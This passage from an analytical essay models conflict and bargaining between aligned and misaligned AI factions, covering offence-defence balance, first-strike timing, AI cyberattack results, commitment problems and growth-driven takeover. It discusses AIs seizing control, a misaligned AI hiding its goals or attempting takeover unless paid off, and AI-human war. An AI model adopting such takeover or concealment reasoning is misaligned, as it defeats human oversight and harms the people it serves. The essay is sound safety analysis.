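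The shift to defence happens only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage is enough to stop an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, so doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with enough interceptors to change this. They think swarms of defensive drones might provide enough coverage, because drones can hover and coordinate.

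The software model also leaves out factors that would help an attacker. An attacker may need only one flaw to get in, so a defender who finds 99 out of 100 might still be breached. Developers also add flaws whenever they write new code, and the defender is safe only if it finds them faster than they appear. But if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated searching unclear, but expect very effective tools to favour defence.

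*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths from war don't measure the balance between offence and defence. This seems right, since there could be few deaths because defence is strong or because weak states give in without a fight. The paper is responding to people who infer that the balance hardly changes because death rates from war have no obvious long-run trend, though it grants that the lack of a trend is interesting.

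The balance also affects how much the sides lose in a conflict, and so how wide the bargaining range is. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage is less bad than a moderate one, because wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. That ranking could be misleading for an aligned faction, because even a quick, small war could eliminate it.

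### Lag, attack time and defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure the contest in time instead of resources. Their model has two AIs, one of which starts developing before the other. The lag is the interval between their starts. Both take equally long to become capable of attacking or defending. From then on, the leader needs a certain attack time to plan and carry out an attack, and the other AI needs a certain defence time to protect itself. The leader wins outright if

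attack time < lag + defence time

The development period cancels out because both AIs go through it. More computing power or intelligence matters only if it changes one of the three times in the formula.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each of the three times with a bell-curve distribution. The table shows their two numerical cases, with standard deviations in brackets. They don't specify a unit, but days would be a natural choice.

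| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the first case, the leader can attack almost two months before its rival has a defence. In the second, the rival's defence is ready after 18 days on average, but the attack takes 30. The outcome is very sensitive to the lag. If the lag in the second case were 27 days instead of 15, the chance of a single winner would be 50 percent, and at 36 days about 98 percent.

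This is in effect a contest success function in which a small lead in time can decide the whole outcome. It doesn't depend on shares of power, so a faction with 45 percent of the world's computing could lose all of it by being a few weeks late.

Several assumptions favour the attacker. An attack always succeeds against an AI that hasn't finished its defence, and the victim never recovers. The AI that is behind can't strike first, and it has to catch up before it can defend itself. The leader knows that it is ahead, attacks as soon as it can, and has only one rival to defeat. The two AIs can't avoid the conflict by bargaining. The assumption that a completed defence always holds favours the defender.

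Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions. They still expect the leader to attack when it has a choice, unless failure would harm it, for example because other AIs would refuse to trade with it. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because another AI may already be preparing an attack. More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to divide its resources among several attacks that must all succeed. If each attack independently had a 90 percent chance of success, a leader with nine rivals would have only a 39 percent chance of defeating them all.

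The cases above assume that both AIs follow the same rules, but aligned and misaligned AIs might not. Suppose an aligned leader won't attack a rival that hasn't done anything yet, and builds a defence instead. The rival can defeat it only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the first case, the lag plus the attack time is 66 days and the defence time is 3 days, so both AIs survive. If the misaligned AI is ahead, it attacks and takes everything. An aligned faction that leads half the time would then share the world half the time and get nothing otherwise, so its average share would be well below half unless it got nearly everything when they shared.

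The chance of a single winner depends mostly on the lag. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the lag is probably months, attack and defence probably take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. They expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete and to grow if capabilities improve in unpredictable jumps. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks it more likely that several AIs survive than only one, partly because competitors are close together and partly because extra intelligence brings less than proportional gains. But narrow gaps would help several AIs survive only if attacks take longer than the gaps last, and attack times may be shrinking too.

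### Evidence from cyberattacks

AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reports that both OpenAI models took over a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

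The jump from no successes to success in every completed run looks more like a threshold than a gradual improvement with capability. If contests between AIs are similar, being one model generation behind could matter far more than having slightly less computing power. The price of $168 suggests that an attacker with a small share of the world's resources could afford a great many attempts.

But nobody was actively defending the network by watching for intruders, cutting off their access or patching the flaws they used. The models also ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the result is evidence about attack time against a rival that has stopped defending itself. It doesn't show how well an equally capable AI would defend against these attacks.

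Attacks on real organisations are a better test of that, though a less controlled one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also succeeded. These attacks show that defended targets can lose, but the 2025 campaign fell far short of succeeding in every run. The models involved were weaker than those AISI tested in December, so that record may already understate the danger.

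AI is improving defence too. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 deliberately planted software flaws and patched 43 of them. This kind of progress would eventually favour the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where patching a flaw takes no resources once the defender has found it.

Patching has proved slow and risky in practice. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the patches can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such work. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as it finds one, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine without breaking anything. This delay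 adds to the defence time, but it would shrink if AIs ran the defender's systems as well as searching them for flaws.

The evidence so far fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which better tools help attackers more. It doesn't show whether the later part will arrive before some faction can use its advantage. It is also almost entirely about software. A faction that loses control of its computers might still hold power stations, chip factories and weapons, so a successful cyberattack might not decide the war.

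### Fighting over interstellar distances

If most resources are around distant stars, the balance between attack and defence there could matter more than the balance on Earth. The main argument that defence would have the advantage there is distance. An attack on a rival ten light-years away takes at least ten years to arrive, which adds ten years to the attack time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula. In their first case, a lead of 60 days makes a single winner almost certain, but that lead would not help against a rival that far away if the rival could build a defence within ten years.

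The attacker also has to bring its forces with it, while the defender can use all the energy and material around its own star. A spacecraft travelling at 10 percent of the speed of light would take 100 years to cover ten light-years. Light from its launch would arrive after 10 years, so a defender watching closely could have 90 years to prepare. Malicious code sent by radio would travel at the speed of light, but the defender could refuse to run it.

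The case for offence rests on very fast projectiles. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the same journey takes 10.1 years, and the defender gets about five weeks' warning. Each kilogram would hit with the energy of roughly 130 megatons of TNT. Stopping these projectiles is closer to missile defence than to patching software, since a defender can hardly cover every path into a planetary system. A planet can't dodge, but a civilisation spread across millions of small, moving habitats would be a much harder target and might be able to retaliate from those that survived.

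Launching such projectiles would take an enormous amount of energy, at least as much as they deliver. They can also only destroy, so a faction that wants to use the resources around a rival's star has to send something that slows down on arrival, which gives the defender more warning and an easier target. A faction that just wants its rival gone doesn't need to slow anything down. Defence is therefore more likely to hold between factions that want each other's resources than against one that is content to destroy them.

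## Why factions might fight when a deal is possible

Both factions lose something by fighting, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to war. Countries in the same position still fight. Fearon gives three reasons why even rational leaders might: each side has private information about its own strength, neither can trust the other to keep a deal, or the prize can't be divided. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that indivisible prizes cause wars only because the sides can't trust each other, which would reduce the three reasons to two.

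### Private information

Suppose two sides are bargaining over $100, as in Fearon's example, and each is certain it would win a fight. Fighting would cost each side $20, so each expects to end up with $80, and no split gives both that much. Rational sides with the same information wouldn't disagree this much, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but a weak side gains by claiming to be strong.

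Suppose an aligned faction has either a 10 percent chance of winning a war (weak) or a 40 percent chance (strong), and its misaligned rival thinks the two are equally likely. Each side would lose 5 percent of the total value by fighting. A weak aligned faction would accept as little as 5 percent of the total, and a strong one would accept no less than 35 percent. If the rival offers 35 percent, it avoids war and keeps 65 percent. If it offers 5 percent, it keeps 95 percent if the aligned faction is weak and gets an average of 55 percent from a war if the faction is strong. The low offer gives the rival 75 percent on average, so it makes that offer and accepts an even chance of war.

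The aligned faction can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because it would make the same announcement if it were weak. If the rival were more than 75 percent sure of facing a strong opponent, it would offer 35 percent, and a weak aligned faction would get that share despite having only a 10 percent chance of winning a war. Private information can therefore lead either to a war that one side wins or to a peaceful division that doesn't match each side's real chance of winning.

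A signal is more believable if a weak side would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. But some of these signals work because they create a real risk of war. Warnings that a weak side would also give are easy to dismiss. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already expected some "blustering" from St Petersburg.

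A side may also be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI factions would have this problem with software flaws, since an AI that demonstrates an attack on its rival's computers shows the rival what to patch.

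Powell thinks private information explains too little about war. Fighters usually learn each other's strength within a few years, yet some wars go on much longer. And Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming increasingly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

### Indivisible prizes

Most of what AI factions would want, such as computing power, energy and stars, is easy to divide, but control of a single AI that governs all the others might not be. Suppose the aligned faction has a 40 percent chance of winning a war over such a prize, and the war would destroy a tenth of its value. On average, fighting would be worth 36 percent of the prize to the aligned faction and 54 percent to its rival. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 40 and 60 percent, so both should prefer the lottery.

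Whichever faction loses the lottery will be tempted to fight. If the aligned faction loses, it gets nothing by honouring the result and 36 percent on average by fighting. Its rival would be even more tempted to fight if it lost. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. A lottery could still work if the system that ran it also transferred control to the winner before the loser could react.

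### When power is about to shift

Suppose the aligned faction has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, but its rival is improving faster. In a year, the aligned faction's chance will be 10 percent and will stay there. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, both now and in the future, and the winner would take the rest. Both sides have linear returns and care mainly about the long run.

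If the aligned faction fights today, it gets 36 percent on average. If it waits, the rival could get 81 percent on average by fighting and won't settle for less, so the aligned faction can get at most 19 percent. It may get as little as 9 percent, which is what it would get on average by fighting then. It therefore prefers to fight now.

| Share of everything that a war destroys | Aligned faction's average share from fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
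|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 36% | 19% |
| 20% | 32% | 28% |
| 23% | 31% | 31% |
| 30% | 28% | 37% |

In Powell's model, a patient side whose chance of winning is about to fall by Δ will fight now if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the fraction of everything that a war would destroy. If the aligned faction's chance is about to fall by 0.30, it fights if a war would destroy less than about 23 percent. If most of what is at stake is distant stars, and a war on Earth would destroy only a thousandth of the total, a fall of about a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

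Fighting this war today gives the rival 54 percent on average, so both sides would do better if the aligned faction permanently received between 36 and 46 percent. But even if the rival sincerely offers 40 percent forever, it can demand new terms once the odds have shifted, and the aligned faction will then accept anything above 9 percent rather than fight. Promising a larger share doesn't help, because it gives the rival more to gain by breaking the promise.

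Compensating the aligned faction in advance doesn't help much either. Even if it got everything produced during the year before the shift, this would make up for its later losses only if that year were worth at least 21 percent of the entire future. For factions that care about billions of years, almost any shift in power is too fast for advance compensation to work.

Fearon points out that a declining side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, Germany's leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk a war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

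In the example, a war fought now would destroy a tenth of the prize and give the winner the rest, with today's odds of victory. On average, this is much better for human values than waiting, but it leaves a 60 percent chance that they get nothing. If the misaligned faction were the one in decline, for instance because researchers had found a way to make aligned AIs more capable, it would have the same reason to attack early.

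The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving away the sources of its strength instead of making promises. If the rival handed over enough chips and factories to keep the aligned faction's future odds above about 29 percent, the aligned faction would no longer gain by fighting now. Similarly, European powers that gained territory in the past sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

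Such transfers can also cause the problem, because they strengthen whoever receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell explains that the sides can avoid war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a concession that suddenly moves those odds by more than about 11 percentage points will make patient sides fight.

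### First strikes and armed peace

A large advantage to attacking first has a similar effect. Suppose the aligned faction would win 50 percent of the time if it struck first and 30 percent of the time if its rival did, and each side would lose 5 percent of the total value in a war. The aligned faction can then expect 45 percent from striking first, and its rival can expect 65 percent, so neither will accept less to keep the peace. These shares add up to 110 percent, so no division can satisfy both sides.

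Repeated dealings don't solve the problem of first strikes, because the victim may never get the chance to retaliate. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. Cyberattacks between AIs could come closer to giving an advantage that large, because a surprise attack might disable the victim's computers before it could respond.

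Factions might also fight because deterring each other forever can use up more than a war would destroy. If they divide everything 40 to 60 and each puts 15 percent of its share into weapons, they have 34 and 51 percent of the total left to use. If they instead fight a war that destroys a tenth of everything, the winner can take what is left and disarm. With a 40 and 60 percent chance of winning, they would get 36 and 54 percent on average, so both would rather fight. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

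Powell also describes leaders who fight to stay in power. Suppose an aligned faction's leaders control 80 percent of whatever their side gets if they stay in charge and 20 percent if they don't. A peace deal would give their side 45 percent of the total but leave the leaders with only an even chance of staying in charge, so they expect to control 22.5 percent. A war would give their side 36 percent on average, but winning would secure the leaders' position, so they expect to control 28.8 percent. They choose war even though their side gets less on average. This problem can arise in a faction that answers to people, but probably not in a bloc of identical AIs.

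### Could AIs make more credible promises?

AIs may be able to prove their intentions in ways that governments can't. They might inspect each other's code, and if a rival could verify that an AI was honest, that AI could just state how strong it was. Forethought suggests that each side could give AI systems the power to punish that side for breaking a deal, and let the other side inspect those systems. The two sides could also build an AI-run military that enforces the terms against both, or merge so many of their functions that neither can manage alone. A human world police force would be dangerous because whoever captured it would control everyone. An AI enforcer might be safer if both sides had designed its motives and could check that nobody had changed them.

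Inspecting a rival AI's code doesn't reliably reveal its goals, because modern AIs are trained rather than written line by line, and researchers still can't reliably read an AI's goals from its internal numbers. A faction also has to know that the system it inspected is the one its rival is running, and that the rival has no hidden copies. In the shifting-power example, an enforcer built this year would have to withstand a much more capable rival next year. If it could, the promise of 40 percent would be credible and neither side would need to fight.

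In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that bargaining between people and AIs is unusually likely to fail. An AI's score on a test is weak evidence of its chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may not believe an AI could be a serious opponent, in which case they would see no reason to bargain.

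Goldstein expects large shifts in power too, because AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may start improving themselves. The jump in AISI's network tests, described earlier, gives some idea of how sudden such gains could be.

Some of the deals people most want would shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people become weaker if they let the AI improve itself. A partial right to self-improvement is possible, but it still gives the AI part of the advantage that people wanted to prevent.

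Goldstein's remaining worry is that wars between people and AIs would escalate more easily than wars between people. Human enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines, cities or the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, which makes it harder to settle on limits that apply to both sides. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

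These arguments are weaker when aligned AIs negotiate with misaligned ones, since they may think at similar speeds and understand each other's abilities better than people do. But neither would reduce the danger from shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay about states racing to build superintelligence, also treats commitment problems as a bigger danger than private information. Goldstein recommends capping how fast AI capabilities grow, which would address the commitment problem directly if anyone could enforce the cap.

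### An AI with two owners

The factions could build one AI to act for both instead of trusting each other. The obvious design adds up their interests with agreed weights, such as 10 percent for the aligned faction and 90 percent for its rival. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that if an AI's owners have different beliefs, fixed weights are generally inefficient, meaning some other policy would look better to at least one owner and worse to neither.

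In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, although neither cares about the colour.

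In general, an efficient AI multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the AI has since observed. Suppose the aligned faction starts with 10 percent of the weight and its rival with 90 percent, and the AI observes something to which the aligned faction had given a 90 percent chance and its rival a 30 percent chance. The new weights are in the ratio 0.10 × 0.9 to 0.90 × 0.3, or one to three, so the aligned faction now has 25 percent. A second such observation would raise this to 50 percent and a third to 75 percent. If the two factions' probabilities were swapped, the aligned faction would fall to 3.6 percent after one observation and 1.2 percent after two.

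If both sides have linear returns, the side with the larger weight gets everything, as with the partly aligned AI described earlier. A few good predictions could therefore move the aligned faction from nothing to everything. The weights stay fixed only if both owners always assign the same probability to what the AI observes.

This is worrying if people bargain directly with a misaligned AI that predicts the world better than they do, because it would gain more and more control over the joint system without breaking the agreement. People could insist on fixed weights, but they would lose the gains from betting. They could instead adopt the forecasts of an equally capable aligned AI. If the two AIs had the same evidence, they might disagree so little that the weights would hardly change.

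The theorem assumes that the owners disagree even though each knows what the other believes. It also doesn't ensure that they keep their agreement. Critch and Russell note that the gains depend on both owners being willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. An owner whose weight has fallen sharply by then has a strong reason to leave. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) expects the parties to build separate, competing systems if negotiating over a joint one is too difficult.

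### Deals before anyone knows who will lead

Some bargains are possible only while the future is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house that has already burned down. In Forethought's example, either the United States or China wins 10,000 units of resources and the other gets 1. The table shows how quickly the opportunity to bargain can shrink, assuming that both countries have logarithmic returns to resources.

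| Leader's chance of winning everything | Least the leader will accept | Least the other side will accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split is acceptable to both sides until one has about a 92 percent chance of winning. Above that, the leader demands more than half, and once it is certain to win, it has nothing to gain from a deal. Delay therefore leads first to a worse division for the side that is behind and then to winner-take-all. If both have linear returns, an early deal has no value as insurance, though it could still spare them the damage of a war.

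An early deal also has to hold after both sides learn who is ahead, when the leader could gain by breaking it. Forethought considers limiting the first deal to resources that will be useful within, say, 20 years. That makes the deal less risky to sign, but the stronger side will get better terms when they renegotiate. The aligned faction faced the same problem when its odds were about to fall. Forethought is unsure whether any of its enforcement methods would work for such high stakes but is more hopeful than not.

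A commenter on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) suggests that the two countries build a single superintelligence that reflects on what is good and acts for both. Each government presumably expects fair reflection to favour its own values, so both could like the deal, much as Alice and Bob both like their bet. Another commenter replies that countries able to cooperate this well should agree not to build a superintelligence until they know how to do so safely.

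### Trading with partly misaligned AIs

Misaligned AIs might be willing to trade long before they are strong enough to fight a war. *Agenda*, a proposal for the infrastructure such trade would need, imagines an AI with a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. Its best options now are to hide or to try to take over, because developers would probably shut it down if it admitted what it wanted. The proposal would let it offer not to try in return for a fifth of the resources. If the developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5 percent, its share would fall accordingly.

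Distrust also increases how much an AI would demand in a deal. An AI with linear returns that thought the developers had only a 50 percent chance of keeping their word would want twice as much, which is 40 percent before it knew about the defences and 10 percent after. Security therefore reduces how much the developers have to offer, as well as making takeover less likely, but their reputation affects the amount just as much.

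To negotiate, both sides would have to reveal secrets that the other could use against them. *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box", a secure system in which an AI delegate for each side bargains using that side's private information. Only the result would leave the box, and the delegates' memories would then be erased. Even the result would reveal something, since an AI that settles for 5 percent probably doesn't have a strong plan. The AI would also have to believe that the box wasn't a trap, so under the proposal developers would publicly promise never to use a fake one. Keeping that promise would rule out some useful safety tests, because testers often look for misalignment by putting models in staged situations.

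A company could build a reputation for keeping its word through small deals, as long as the trust it would lose by breaking any one of them is worth more than what it would gain. For example, it might let an AI pursue a harmless interest if the AI admits to an unwanted goal. Sharing out the universe is much harder, since no company can commit all of humanity to a deal. The company would also have to avoid rewarding AIs that invent threats to get concessions.

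These deals can't make up for a weak position. In the proposal's most extreme case, an AI with a 99.9 percent chance of taking over offers people a thousandth of the reachable universe. People should accept if they believe the AI will keep its word, but an AI that strong would have little reason to do so unless something other than people's power held it to the deal.

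## Whether shares last as factions grow

A faction's share of influence can shrink even if every rival keeps its promises, because the rivals may grow faster. Suppose an aligned faction produces a tenth of the world's output and a misaligned one produces the rest, and neither takes anything from the other. The split stays at 10 to 90 only if both grow at the same rate.

### Growth that speeds up with size

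If both factions grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares never change. Countries have grown roughly like this in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years. But small differences in growth rate compound. If safety precautions held the aligned faction to 9 percent growth a year while its rival grew 10 percent, the aligned share would fall from 10 percent to 4.3 percent in a century.

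Advanced AI could also make growth depend on size. At present, a country can use its output to build more machines but can't quickly produce more people to run them. If AI and robots did all the work, output could pay for more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Tom Davidson explores where this could lead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the formula

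Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, Y(t) is its output at time t, and k sets the overall speed. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy nine times as large grows nine times as fast. The table shows the two factions with k = 1.

| Time | Larger side's output | Smaller side's output | Smaller side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 10% |
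| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.105 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.111 | 1.2% |
| 1.1 | 90 | 0.112 | 0.12% |

The smaller side never shrinks, but it grows only 12 percent while the larger side grows a hundredfold. Shortly after the last row, the formula gives the larger side infinite output. That is impossible, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but by then the smaller side may already have a negligible share.

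How far the shares diverge depends on how strongly size affects growth and on how much the factions grow before physical limits stop them. The next table varies both but keeps the same starting shares.

| Change in a side's growth rate when its output doubles | Smaller side's share once the larger has grown tenfold | Once the larger has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 29% | 38% | 49% |
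| Stays the same | 10% | 10% |
| Rises by 7% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| Doubles | 1.2% | 0.01% |

Only the second row preserves a proportional split. If larger economies grow more slowly than smaller ones, the factions end up nearly equal. If larger economies grow even slightly faster, a long enough boom leaves the smaller faction with a very small share.

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. One country could end up with nearly all the world's output only if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in a matter of weeks.

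### Trade and blocs

In these examples, each side grows on its own. If the two sides trade freely, they are in effect one economy, and both can grow at the rate its combined size allows. Their shares then stay constant.

The larger faction gains little from free trade, and much less than the smaller one does. With k = 1, both factions start with a growth rate of 1 if they trade freely. Without trade, the larger one starts at 0.9 and the smaller one at 0.1. A misaligned faction that cares more about its eventual share of the stars than its current output therefore has a reason to refuse to trade, or to demand terms that leave the aligned faction with almost no gain.

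A faction with less than half of total output can't pull away by refusing to trade, because the others can trade among themselves. In Davidson's example, the United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading as growth sped up, the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the US could pass half by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would give the US about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

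A side that starts with a bare majority gains share slowly at first. If two sides start with 51 and 49 percent and grow according to Davidson's formula, the smaller side's share falls to 42 percent by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and to 16 percent by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold.

A small aligned faction can be a valuable ally if no rival has a majority. Suppose two misaligned factions have 45 and 35 percent of output, and the aligned faction has 20 percent. If the aligned faction joins the smaller misaligned one, their bloc has 55 percent and can outgrow the larger one. But the aligned faction's partner then has almost two-thirds of the remaining output, and can outgrow the aligned faction too.

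Davidson illustrates the same problem with 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 form a new bloc and outgrow the other 25. If this continued, the bloc would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2 people. People who see this coming might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind.

With ten equal factions, the successive blocs would have 6, 4, 3 and 2 members. If the blocs formed at random, an aligned faction would have a one-in-five chance of being one of the last two, which would each hold half of everything. Its expected share would still be a proportional 10 percent, even though eight of the ten factions would end up with almost nothing.

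Davidson gives several reasons why the first bloc might go ahead despite the danger. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to commit themselves never to split. They might share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one part from breaking away. He finds the last two the most convincing. A bloc made of copies of one misaligned AI, all working towards the same outcome, would have even less reason than a country to worry about splitting, while an aligned faction that serves people with conflicting interests would have more.

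Depending on others' products makes it harder for a country to outgrow the rest, and no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example, and if the US lost access to them, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. Its output would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep outgrowing the rest.

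These figures assume that losing trade hurts everyone equally. If a break in trade cut the misaligned faction's output by 95 percent and the aligned faction's by half, their outputs would fall from 90 and 10 to 4.5 and 5. An aligned faction that controlled an essential step in making chips could therefore be safe, but only until its rival learned to make them without its help.

### Copying the leader's technology

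The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A leader has to discover new technologies, which those behind can then copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for long periods of the 20th century, largely by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by including in its announcement a graph showing that o1 performed better when it used more computing power to answer.

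A leader that sells access to its AI lets customers train their own models on the AI's output, and if it sells robots, customers can take them apart. A leader could refuse to sell, but it would lose income, and other companies in the same country would want the business. Davidson also expects American AIs to direct workers and machines in German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. The first advanced robots, and the robots they build, would then be in Germany.

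He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It might make that effort if a small group seized power, or if the US and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A misaligned faction could find this easier than a country would. If it is a single AI or many copies of one, it has no competing companies eager to sell its secrets. Davidson says much the same about a single company, which he thinks could conceivably outgrow the world. In his example, the company monopolizes the best AI long enough to acquire $1 trillion of factories and equipment and then expand them for nine more months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If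 it doubled once a year, which is closer to Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He originally thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world, but later added that this seemed more plausible if the company started with the much better AI that might exist after a burst of automated software research.

Copying also has to keep up with the leader. Engineers may need months or years to take apart a new product and learn how to make it. If the leader's AIs were advancing technology a hundred times faster than people could, the product would be obsolete before the engineers had finished. But if the engineers' own AIs were nearly as good as the leader's, copying would speed up as well. The spread of technology therefore protects an aligned faction much better if it is slightly behind than if it is far behind.

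Even a faction that copied everything might not catch up in size. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), point out that poor countries have been able to catch up because they had plenty of workers who became far more productive with imported machines. If machines did all the work, this advantage would disappear, and countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. If growth didn't depend on size, AI factions would likewise keep their shares. A faction with a tenth of the factories and all of its rival's technology would keep producing about a tenth of the output.

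### How large leads are now

Open-weight models are a good indicator of how far technology spreads. Their developers publish the models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. The lag between these models and the best closed ones is a rough upper limit on how far behind a well-equipped group has to be. Leading developers are presumably closer to each other than that.

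In its collection of findings *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag of these models at around three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills.

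*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and suggests that the gap between open models and the frontier has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) instead described the gap as closing. In August, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills.

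These estimates use different tests and show no clear trend, but all of them put the lag at less than a year. They compare only publicly available models, so they miss any lead a developer has in models it uses only internally. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

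A lag of a few months reduces a faction's share more when growth is faster. If two factions are identical except that one is four months behind, the one behind produces 44 percent of total output when output doubles every year, 33 percent when it doubles every four months, and 6 percent when it doubles every month. A lag that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive as growth speeds up, unless the lag also shrinks.

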